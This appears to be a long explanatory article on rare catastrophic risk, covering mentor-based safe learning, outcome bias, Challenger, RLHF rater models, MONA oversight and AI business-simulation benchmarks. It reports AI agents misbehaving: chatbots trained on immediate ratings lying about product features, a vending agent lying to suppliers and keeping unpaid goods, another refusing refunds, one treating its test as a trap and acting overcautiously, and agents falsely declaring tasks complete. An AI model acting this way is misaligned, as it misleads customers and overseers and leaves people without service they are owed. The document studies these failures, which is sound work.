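The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. In each round it picks a rule according to these weights, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose the action that this rule now proposes. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Learning the rule limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk of each one. The algorithm uses a stricter test of similarity when the planned run is longer, so the total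 risk can fall as the run length increases.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from survival to reward. A robot that never leaves the depot is safe but earns no reward. In the new setting, actions can permanently change which states the agent can reach, there are no resets, and the number of states can be infinite.

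Regret now compares the mentor's total reward with the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. This avoids the flaw in asymptotic optimality, because an agent's regret keeps growing if it falls into a trap that the mentor avoids. The paper proves that average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question can both approach zero.

The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the earlier safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving into particular groups of states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all such payoffs must visit states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor, so it collects nearly the same reward.

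The guarantee becomes useful very slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers. The table shows how the paper's limit on the number of questions grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of a million rounds spent asking | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need much less help. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

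### How good the mentor has to be

All these guarantees measure the agent against the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds, and an agent that does equally well has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

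It can be hard to tell whether a mentor is safe, because mentors also learn only from what they have survived. A courier who has walked through the crowd 50 times without trouble may honestly recommend the direct route. But if each trip carried a 1% risk, 61% of couriers would still complete 50 trips without trouble. A robot that followed the courier's advice would copy a habit based on the same one-sided evidence as its own.

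Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that acts on its own when exploiting what it knows but leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. In a small simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the long-run guarantee again measures performance from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't rule out an early disaster.

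Cohen and colleagues also explain why a mentor who acts can be safer than one who only vetoes the agent's plans. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed one. If a mentor could reliably spot risky actions, a veto would be better because it would interfere less with the agent's work.

### When similar situations are not similar

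Local generalization fails if danger rises suddenly between situations that look alike. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a similarity measure based on size alone would place two very different cases close together. They argue that a better description of the spots would place these cases far apart, and that the agent doesn't need the full description as long as it can measure the distances between cases correctly.

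This is still a strong requirement, because the theory needs perfect distances, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem. If the robot's sensors only count people, a crowd of 200 angry football fans looks the same as the 200 shoppers it met yesterday, so the robot won't ask for help. But without some assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's rule is simple, because a single mistake can be fatal however familiar the situation looks.

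A mentor may also be too expensive or unable to answer in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on others. Declining to act suits a delivery robot that can wait at the depot, but would not help a car on a motorway, where doing nothing is also dangerous.

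Agents could also learn from accidents they survive. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful afterwards, but say their model doesn't yet include this kind of learning. Suppose the crowd knocks the robot over on 10% of trips and destroys it on 1%. The robot then has a 91% chance of being knocked over at least once before it is destroyed. That would be a useful warning only if the robot already had some reason to connect being knocked over with being destroyed.

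## How human evaluators judge before the consequences arrive

A mentor who knows the crowd only from walking through it must judge a rare danger from a small sample. So must anyone who watches a few of the robot's trips before deciding whether to trust it. Psychologists call this a decision from experience, and they call a choice made after reading the odds a decision from description. People often make opposite choices in the two situations.

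Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes a high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and seizures in about 1 in 14,000. Parents can look these figures up. Doctors know them too, but they have also vaccinated many children and seen hardly any side effects, so doctors and parents may disagree about the vaccine.

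### Rare events in small samples

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could press each one as often as they liked, for free, to see a sample outcome. When they felt ready, they chose one button for a single draw for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 students.

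| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
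| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In the first two rows the gamble's rare outcome is the bad one, and sampling made the gamble much more popular. In the other four the rare outcome is the good one, and sampling made the gamble less popular. Students who sampled therefore chose as if rare events were rarer than they are. (The difference in the fourth row is small enough to be chance.)

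The second row is closest to the robot's direct route. Its gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss, yet nearly three quarters of the students who sampled it chose it.

One reason is that the students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. Averaged over the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. In the second row, all 12 students who saw fewer losses of 32 than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

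Small samples mislead most evaluators, even though the estimates drawn from them are right on average. Suppose each trip through the crowd has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and 1,000 evaluators each watch 20 trips, with a new robot replacing any that is destroyed. About 818 evaluators see no destruction and may put the hazard at zero. The other 182 see at least one robot destroyed and would estimate 5% or more. The estimates average to the correct 1%, though no single evaluator arrives at that figure.

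People also seem to give recent results more weight than old ones. The second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest results, so people can give it too little weight even when they have a long record. In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, people chose repeatedly between the options in the first row and saw the result each time. They took the gamble 63% of the time, whereas only 20% of people took it in a 1979 study by Kahneman and Tversky that described the odds.

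Psychologists disagree about how much of this comes from biased judgement. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Fox and Hadar attribute the gap to sampling error, but argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain it. If the only problem is that people see too few rare events, a longer test will help. But if they also give old results too little weight, they may discount a crash from last spring however long the record is.

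### Near misses

A record can include warnings such as near misses, in which something goes wrong and only chance prevents a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were different.

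In a second set of studies, people who knew about near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Whether evaluators should feel safer after the robot survives a grab depends on what they already know. Suppose an evaluator thinks the robot's crowd is one of two kinds. In a harmless crowd, someone grabs the robot on 1% of trips and never damages it. In a dangerous crowd, someone grabs it on 10% of trips and one grab in ten destroys it, so it has the usual 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. A grab that the robot survives is then nine times as likely in the dangerous crowd. Seeing one should make the evaluator more worried, and it would take about 23 trips without a grab to cancel out that evidence.

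If the log records only whether the robot came back, the grab counts as another completed trip, and the evaluator becomes slightly more confident when the grab should have made them less confident.

An evaluator who already knows how often people grab the robot, and is unsure only whether a grab can destroy it, has reason to worry slightly less after each grab that does no harm. But that evaluator should still be more worried than someone who knows that nobody ever touches the robot.

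### Judging a decision by its result

People also judge a single decision by how it turned out. This is often sensible. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that a bad result can be evidence that the decision-maker ignored something they knew, and that a series of results can teach an observer the odds. Psychologists call it outcome bias when the observer judges by the result despite already knowing the odds and everything the decision-maker knew.

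In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their ratings were also higher after good outcomes.

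Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so another experiment used money and a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a person turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when the person declined it. Students rated taking the sure $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

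In the last experiment, 58 of the 111 students imagined a partner who drew one card from a deck of unknown make-up and then one from an ordinary deck, with a red card worth $20 to both of them. Switching decks makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards. The partner who lost both times had therefore made the better choice and deserved the higher rating. But after two losses, 12 students became less willing to let the partner choose for them again and 3 became more willing. After two wins, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing. The other 53 students imagined a partner who used the ordinary deck first, and they showed the same bias.

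Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation scenario with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one result. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, far fewer than the students' answers would suggest. Even among those 44, average ratings for the two outcomes differed by 0.75. The replication used a single scenario, and neither study included people who rated the decision without knowing the result, so it isn't clear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

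Outcome bias is more dangerous when catastrophes are rare. About 99 in 100 trips through the crowd end well, so nearly everyone who judges the route by the result of one trip will approve of it. The few who see a robot destroyed will condemn the route, perhaps for the wrong reason, but an evaluator who runs a short test is unlikely to see that happen.

### The space shuttle Challenger

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, when hot gas escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in one of its booster rockets. Unlike the physician in the rating experiments, whose patient had known odds, NASA did not know the odds of an accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how the agency used earlier flights to judge the risk.

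Estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. If management's estimate were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Yet about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

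The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last could not show that the shuttle was safe, since 24 safe flights in a row are 79% likely even if each flight has a 1 in 100 risk of disaster. The condition of the seals was more useful evidence. Gas had eroded them on several of those flights, although the designers had not intended any erosion, and Feynman called this "a clue that something was wrong."

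On one earlier flight, the erosion had gone a third of the way through the seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials felt reassured and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compares this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Although the bridge is still standing, it has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Nobody understood why some flights eroded the seals more than others, so nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

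NASA loosened its standards for the shuttle's main engines in a similar way. Its original rule, taken from civil aviation, limited an engine to half the time that two test engines had each run without failing, and it counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When the earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that time. Later it proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that inspecting the blades between flights might make this safe, but only if cracks always grew slowly enough for a blade to last a mission.

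Feynman wrote the appendix after the accident, so readers might suspect it of outcome bias too. Baron and Hershey suggest testing for this by reconsidering the decision using only what people knew when they made it. Feynman's argument passes this test because the erosion records, the cracked blades and the count of failed rockets all existed before the launch. The argument would have been just as good if Challenger had landed safely.

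### What a rater prefers in a clip

Human judgement now helps to train AI systems directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually start by training a model on examples of good behaviour. They then ask raters to choose the better of two outputs, such as two chatbot replies or two short clips of a robot or game-playing agent. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then train the first model to maximise the predicted reward.

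To work back from choices to rewards, developers need a theory of how raters choose. The usual one gives each clip a score and sets the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

1 / (1 + e^(−(score 1 − score 2)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. The dispute is over what the score measures.

In the partial return model, which most researchers use, the score is the sum of the rewards within the clip. In the regret model, proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a clip scores higher the less its decisions cost compared with the best ones available. If the environment has no randomness, the regret of a clip is

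best total obtainable from the start − (reward in the clip + best total obtainable from the end)

and the score is minus the regret.

Suppose the delivery robot has ten minutes left in its shift and is at the top of a hill with a sharp bend at the bottom. In the first clip, it races downhill for a minute and earns 2 points. The clip ends just before the bend, when the robot is going too fast to avoid a crash. In the second clip, it goes down slowly for a minute, earns 1 point, and can still earn 1 point in each of the remaining nine minutes.

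| | Fast clip | Slow clip |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | 2 | 1 |
| Best total obtainable from the end | 0 | 9 |
| Regret, compared with a best total of 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Chance that a rater prefers it, partial return model | 73% | 27% |
| Chance that a rater prefers it, regret model | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The regret model fits this example only if the rater notices the bend. A rater who thinks the fast robot can carry on as normal will expect it to earn another 9 points, the same as the slow one. The end of the clip then makes no difference to the comparison, and both models predict that the rater will prefer the fast clip 73% of the time.

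### Which model fits people

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested the partial return and regret models on people's choices between clips. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the regret model fitted those choices better and led to learned reward functions closer to what people wanted. The 2025 paper considers the reverse approach, in which developers influence raters to choose the way a model assumes. It says the partial return model remains attractive because it is simpler and much research already depends on it. It also says the main method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either model.

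The task in the 2022 experiment had no randomness, so a good decision always led to a good result. When chance plays a part, the regret model scores each action by its expected consequences, so bad luck does not lower the score. The students in Baron and Hershey's study rated decisions lower after bad luck even when they knew the odds, so the model may fit people less well in risky tasks than it did in the 2022 experiment.

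*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if raters judge by regret while the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The training program then learns the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available, and treats it as reward. On the hill, going slowly has an advantage of 0 and racing has one of −8.

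This is not necessarily harmful. Every best action scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves well. The problem is that comparing clips of equal length reveals only the difference between their total scores. If the program subtracted 1 point from every minute of both clips, the partial return model would predict the same choices.

But that change would make the robot race into the bend, because crashing would end its losses. Going slowly would now score −1 in each of ten minutes, or −10 in total, while racing would score −9 in the first minute and nothing after the crash. Martin and colleagues' idealised agent likewise seeks death when every reward is negative. Developers can keep the robot from racing by including clips that continue past the crash and fixing the reward after the crash at zero.

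### Ratings given before the outcome

Raters of a chatbot's advice face a harder version of the hidden bend, because the chatbot can influence what they expect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature they need, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one.

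For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons from a large language model playing the customer. When the model rated the conversation right after deciding what to buy, training the chatbot steadily raised satisfaction but lowered the customers' true utility, which ended up below zero in the shopping task. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products had 8K resolution, when none did.

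The proposed remedy, hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulation of what happens after the purchase. A model of the world generates this simulation, which might show whether the television has the right resolution. With this method, satisfaction and true utility rose together in the shopping task, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

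A customer's forecast depends on what the chatbot has said, so the chatbot can get a better rating by making the forecast more optimistic. If the simulator never sees the conversation, praising the television can't improve the simulated outcome. Simulation therefore removes this incentive to mislead even if the simulated outcome is inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues then tested finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

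| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two chatbots received about equal ratings, so a developer could not have used those ratings to tell which was better. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, they had no significant correlation with true utility. The hindsight chatbot also scored higher than the original model, 0.50 to 0.44, on a separate test of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, although its training had covered only shopping.

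The study is good evidence that people are satisfied with misleading advice until they learn the result. It is weaker evidence about how far human raters would push a chatbot towards giving such advice, because participants chose from a short list of questions and got answers prepared in advance, and a language model supplied the ratings used in training.

### Hindsight when ruin is rare

Every customer who needs 8K resolution will be unhappy with a television that lacks it, so one simulated purchase is enough to expose the lie. But a single simulated trip along the direct route, through the crowd, ends safely 99% of the time. A rater who sees one trip by each route and prefers the higher reward will therefore choose the direct route in 99 of 100 comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices will score the direct route about 4.6 points higher than the other route, which is the natural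 logarithm of 99.

The rater can only say which trip was better, so the reward model would be the same whether the accident in the hundredth comparison prevented one delivery or a working life of deliveries. Rating trips from 1 to 5 would help little, since even the worst disaster can score only 4 points below the best trip.

Simulating further ahead helps raters choose the safe route. A rater who compares one simulated run of each route will choose the safe one more often than not if the runs last at least 77 trips, because by then most robots on the direct route have fallen behind. Liang and colleagues say that complicated situations with several stages will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

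Errors in the simulator don't give a chatbot a reason to lie, but if the simulator leaves out vandals, the rater will judge a run through a crowd to be safe, however long it is.

Developers could also tell raters the odds, if anyone knows them. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, 36% of the students who read about the 10% chance of losing 32 took that gamble, half the share among those who sampled it. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, which is the safer mistake when the event is ruin.

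### Rewarding a forecast instead

*MONA* (2025) relies on the overseer's foresight, which is nearly the opposite of judging in hindsight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a long plan that scores well for reasons its overseer doesn't understand. Under MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent then gains nothing from a plan whose early steps look pointless or suspicious to the overseer.

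An agent can still learn single actions that look better to the overseer than they are. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff on the grounds that cheating in one step is easier to deal with than cheating spread over many. Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in immediate ratings, where the chatbot earned approval by making the future look better than it turned out to be.

When a catastrophe is rare, forecasting has an advantage over hindsight because nobody has to see the catastrophe happen first. Suppose the robot has 1,000 more trips ahead of it, worth 80 points each on the safe route. The direct route earns an average of 9.1 points more on the current trip but puts those 80,000 points at risk. An overseer who shared the shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would deduct 800 points for going direct, and the robot would learn to take the safe route. It would learn the same from any overseer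 who put the risk above about 1 in 8,800, even if every training trip had been safe.

An overseer who shared the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would deduct only 0.8 points, and the robot would learn to go through the crowd. A robot's destruction would do little to correct this, because the agent would lose the reward for that one trip but would not be penalised for the 80,000 points it could no longer earn. Training would continue to favour the direct route unless the overseer revised the estimate after the accident.

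## Simulations in which AI agents can go bankrupt

An overseer who underestimates a rare danger may not find out for years. Researchers can find out much sooner by using simulated businesses. The researchers give an AI agent some money and a simulated season or year to increase it, and the agent can run out of money without harming anyone.

### A season of football betting

In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), language models bet on the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent saw the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, could write code to predict the results, and had to place at least one bet. The simulation then settled the bets against the real results and supplied the latest match data. Each agent started with £220. The paper reports this as £100,000, and the figures below use the same scale.

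The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so betting by the Kelly criterion maximizes expected reward. However, the paper's main table ranks the models by average percentage return.

Grady and colleagues ran five models from early 2026 five times each. All five lost money, with average losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

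Betting almost nothing would have beaten every model's average result. An agent that started with £220, bet one penny on each matchday and lost every bet would have finished 0.5% down. In one run, GPT-5.4 came close to this policy. It concluded that it could not beat the odds and made penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

A person with two years' experience of football models had a week to build one and made 5.1% from 39 bets. That is weak evidence that people can beat these odds, because the person's own model estimated a 38% chance of losing money.

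### Four rankings of the same runs

Which model ranks best depends partly on how the evaluator combines the five runs. The log column below is the average change in log wealth over the season.

| Model | Best run | Mean final money | Mean change in log wealth | Runs that ended at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.1% | £92,063 | about −0.11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +21.5% | £88,771 | −0.15 | 0 |
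| GLM-5 | −14.3% | £48,395 | minus infinity | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33.7% | £34,029 | minus infinity | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −77.7% | £10,421 | minus infinity | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks a close second by its best run, fourth by mean final money and last by the number of runs that lost everything. Its one profitable run accounts for 79% of the money left at the end of its five runs. Someone who had only one bankroll to give it would care more that three of the five runs lost everything.

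Percentage returns treat ruin as a 100% loss, which another run can cancel by doubling its money. On the log scale, ruin scores minus infinity, so no gain can cancel it, but the scale can't rank the bottom three models. Giving ruin a finite score makes it possible to rank them, though the order depends on the score chosen. If a bankrupt run counts as having one penny left of the original £220, Kimi K2.5 averages −5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averages −6.1. If it counts as having more than about £950 left of the scaled £100,000, Gemini moves ahead.

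### Bad forecasts and oversized stakes

Grady and colleagues blame the losses mainly on poor prediction. They compared the agents' probabilities with those implied by the odds, using log loss, which penalises a forecast more the less probability it gave to the actual outcome. All five models did worse than the market on the bets they placed, by 0.016 per bet for the best two and 0.080 for Kimi K2.5.

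These log-loss gaps can be converted into gains or losses of money. If an agent believes a team will win with probability p, and the odds imply q, a full Kelly stake multiplies its wealth by p/q after a win and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) after a loss. The average change in log wealth is therefore the log-loss gap with its sign reversed. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets a season on average. At full Kelly stakes, one bet at a time, a gap of 0.016 would typically have cost it about 84% of its money, but it lost far less because it staked less.

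An agent can have an edge even if its log loss is worse than the market's. Suppose the odds imply 50%, the true chance is 55% and the agent believes 65%. Its forecast is worse than the market's, and betting the full Kelly stake would shrink its wealth over time, but betting half that stake would increase it.

Claude Opus 4.6 made a plainer error before the first match of one run. It gave Burnley, a newly promoted club, a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions, when the odds implied 12.5%. It bet a quarter of the Kelly stake, nearly 8% of its bankroll. With two smaller bets on the same match, it lost 12.7% of its money on the first day. The agent had put a wrong probability into a correct Kelly formula. It then rebuilt its model to rely on the bookmakers' odds and finished the season with close to its starting bankroll.

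Bad forecasts alone need not lead to zero, since staking a fixed fraction of the current balance, one bet at a time, always leaves something. The six ruins therefore also needed stakes that were too large or didn't shrink with the balance:

- One Gemini run placed 13 bets on the second matchday, worth 38% of its bankroll in total, and never recovered.
- Another Gemini run kept its stake at a fixed £10 of the original £220, so each bet took a larger share of the money as its balance fell.
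- A Kimi run staked 98% of its bankroll, about £114,000, on Burnley against Luton by accident, after a long series of badly formatted commands.

In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly formula but never called it when placing bets. One of these was the Kimi run with the accidental bet, where the function would have limited any stake to a quarter of the Kelly amount. In nine runs, which may include some of those seven, the agent sized its bets without the Kelly formula or any other principled rule. Knowing the formula seems to have been much easier for these models than applying it on every matchday.

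In eight runs, the agent declared the task complete while the season was still going on, a failure that involved neither forecasts nor stakes. In one Kimi run, the agent did so 39 times as its balance fell by more than 80%.

### Profits that did not last

Most of the agents tested their strategies on past seasons before betting, and many found a profit that disappeared when the new season began. One Opus run calculated a return of 9,858% on past seasons because its model's data already included the results it was predicting. The run still made a real profit of 21.5%, which Grady and colleagues attributed to cautious stakes.

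One GLM-5 run more than doubled its money by betting on unlikely winners, then lost all its gains in the last 15 matchdays and finished the season 30% down. A test that stopped 15 matchdays earlier would have recorded a profit. Agents that kept updating their models and strategies lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for those that never did, although the stronger language models also adapted more.

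The most profitable run depended heavily on one bet. A GPT-5.4 agent that staked 8% of its balance on each bet had lost about half its money when it won a bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa at odds of 10. If that bet had lost, and the agent had kept staking the same fractions with the same results, the run would have ended about 28% down instead of 34% up. GPT-5.4's average loss would then have been about 20%, and Opus 4.6 would have ranked first.

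Opus ranked first in an earlier version of the benchmark with three runs per model. AI Directory, a news site, reported average losses of 11% for Opus and 13.6% for GPT-5.4. The difference is not statistically significant with five runs either. Extra runs help less than they seem to, because every run bets on the same matches, so an unusual season affects them all. The 2023–24 season had far more goals and fewer draws than normal.

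The bookmakers' margin made the test harder. It averaged about 5.3%, so an agent with no skill would expect to lose about 5% of everything it staked, and even a forecaster slightly better than the market could lose money. However, the season had finished before the models' training data ended, so agents might have remembered some results. One GPT-5.4 agent recalled the score of the opening match, though it then followed its statistical model as instructed. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents exploited such memories, and if any did, it wasn't enough to make their language model profitable on average.

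### A vending machine for a year

More recent models have done well in a different simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over about five runs.

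The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the scores, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

The simulation stops early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that can't pay $2 has almost nothing in its account, so a bankrupt run should count as roughly zero in the average. Four runs that each end with $12,000 and one that goes bankrupt therefore have about the same average as five runs that each end with $9,600.

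The leaderboard also offers a geometric mean, which separates these two cases. If the bankrupt run counts as $1, the first group's geometric mean is about $1,800, while the second group's is still $9,600. If the bankrupt run counts as zero, the first group's geometric mean is also zero, the same problem that minus infinity causes on the log scale.

Readers can get some of this information from the margin of error beside each score. When one of five runs ends at zero, the standard error of the average is at least a quarter of the average. In Andon Labs' September top ten, the stated margin never exceeded a fifth of the score. If those margins are standard errors, none of the ten models had a bankrupt run.

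Weaker models did much worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted that month, reports an average of $35 for the older Grok 4.3, a loss of 93%. The average alone doesn't show how many of its runs went bankrupt.

One of the leaderboard's trend charts compares Chinese and Western models, puts the Chinese ones about 111 days behind and projects that they will catch up in October 2027. A note underneath reads "Only profitable models are included." Excluding unprofitable models may have little effect, since the chart follows only the best model at each date and an unprofitable one could hold that place only early on. But dropping early failures can change the slope of a fitted line, and therefore the projected date. The chart also doesn't show how many models lost money.

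Avoiding bankruptcy is not enough for a high score. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. According to 新智元, the agent recognised that it was being tested and suspected that suppliers' failures and customers' complaints were traps. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution only partly explained the result.

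The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned its money. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 in September, but Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 refused to refund most customers. A real business that behaved this way might face lawsuits or lose its customers later, but the simulation records the score at the end of the year.

### A start-up with dishonest clients

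In He, Jain and colleagues' *YC-Bench* (2026), the agent runs a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees for a simulated year. It chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and pays salaries that rise with every completed job. About a third of clients are dishonest. They offer high pay, but once the agent accepts, they increase the work to at least three times the original amount, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment.

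A run ends when the company's funds fall below zero. That happened in 14 of 36 runs, three for each of 12 models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and neither went bankrupt. GLM-5 had lost half its money on average at football betting, so success in one of these simulations is a poor predictor of success in the other.

The score is again the average of final funds, and a bankrupt run counts as nearly zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000, but two of its three runs went bankrupt, so the third must have ended with about $309,000, and no run finished near the average. Kimi K2.5 ranked above Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged $394,000, although Kimi went bankrupt once and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Ranking models by bankruptcies first would reverse their order.

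Scoring by final funds fixes one fault of cumulative reward, because an agent can't keep credit for money it earned before going bankrupt. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which an agent runs a software company with $1 million for 500 simulated days, uses the same kind of score. But these scores count little or none of the debt a failed company leaves behind. If a company has $10,000 left and must pay $30,000 in salaries tomorrow, even a gamble that is very unlikely to succeed can raise the agent's expected score, since the employees bear most of the loss if it fails, much as the policyholders of De Finetti's insurer would.

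The start-up's failures also came from either poor judgement or overcommitment. He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to agents failing to identify dishonest clients. In two thirds of runs, the agent never wrote a note about avoiding a particular client, even though it could look up how often each client's jobs had failed. The three best models spotted the extra work and wrote down which clients to refuse.

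Accepting too many jobs resembles betting too much, with employees' time as the stake. Staff who work on several jobs divide their time between them, so each job takes longer and can miss its deadline. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any, and it later had as many as 16 under way at once. Of its 17 failed jobs, 41% would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. The overcommitment may be partly due to the instructions, which were to run several jobs at once when possible.

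## How long an AI evaluation should run

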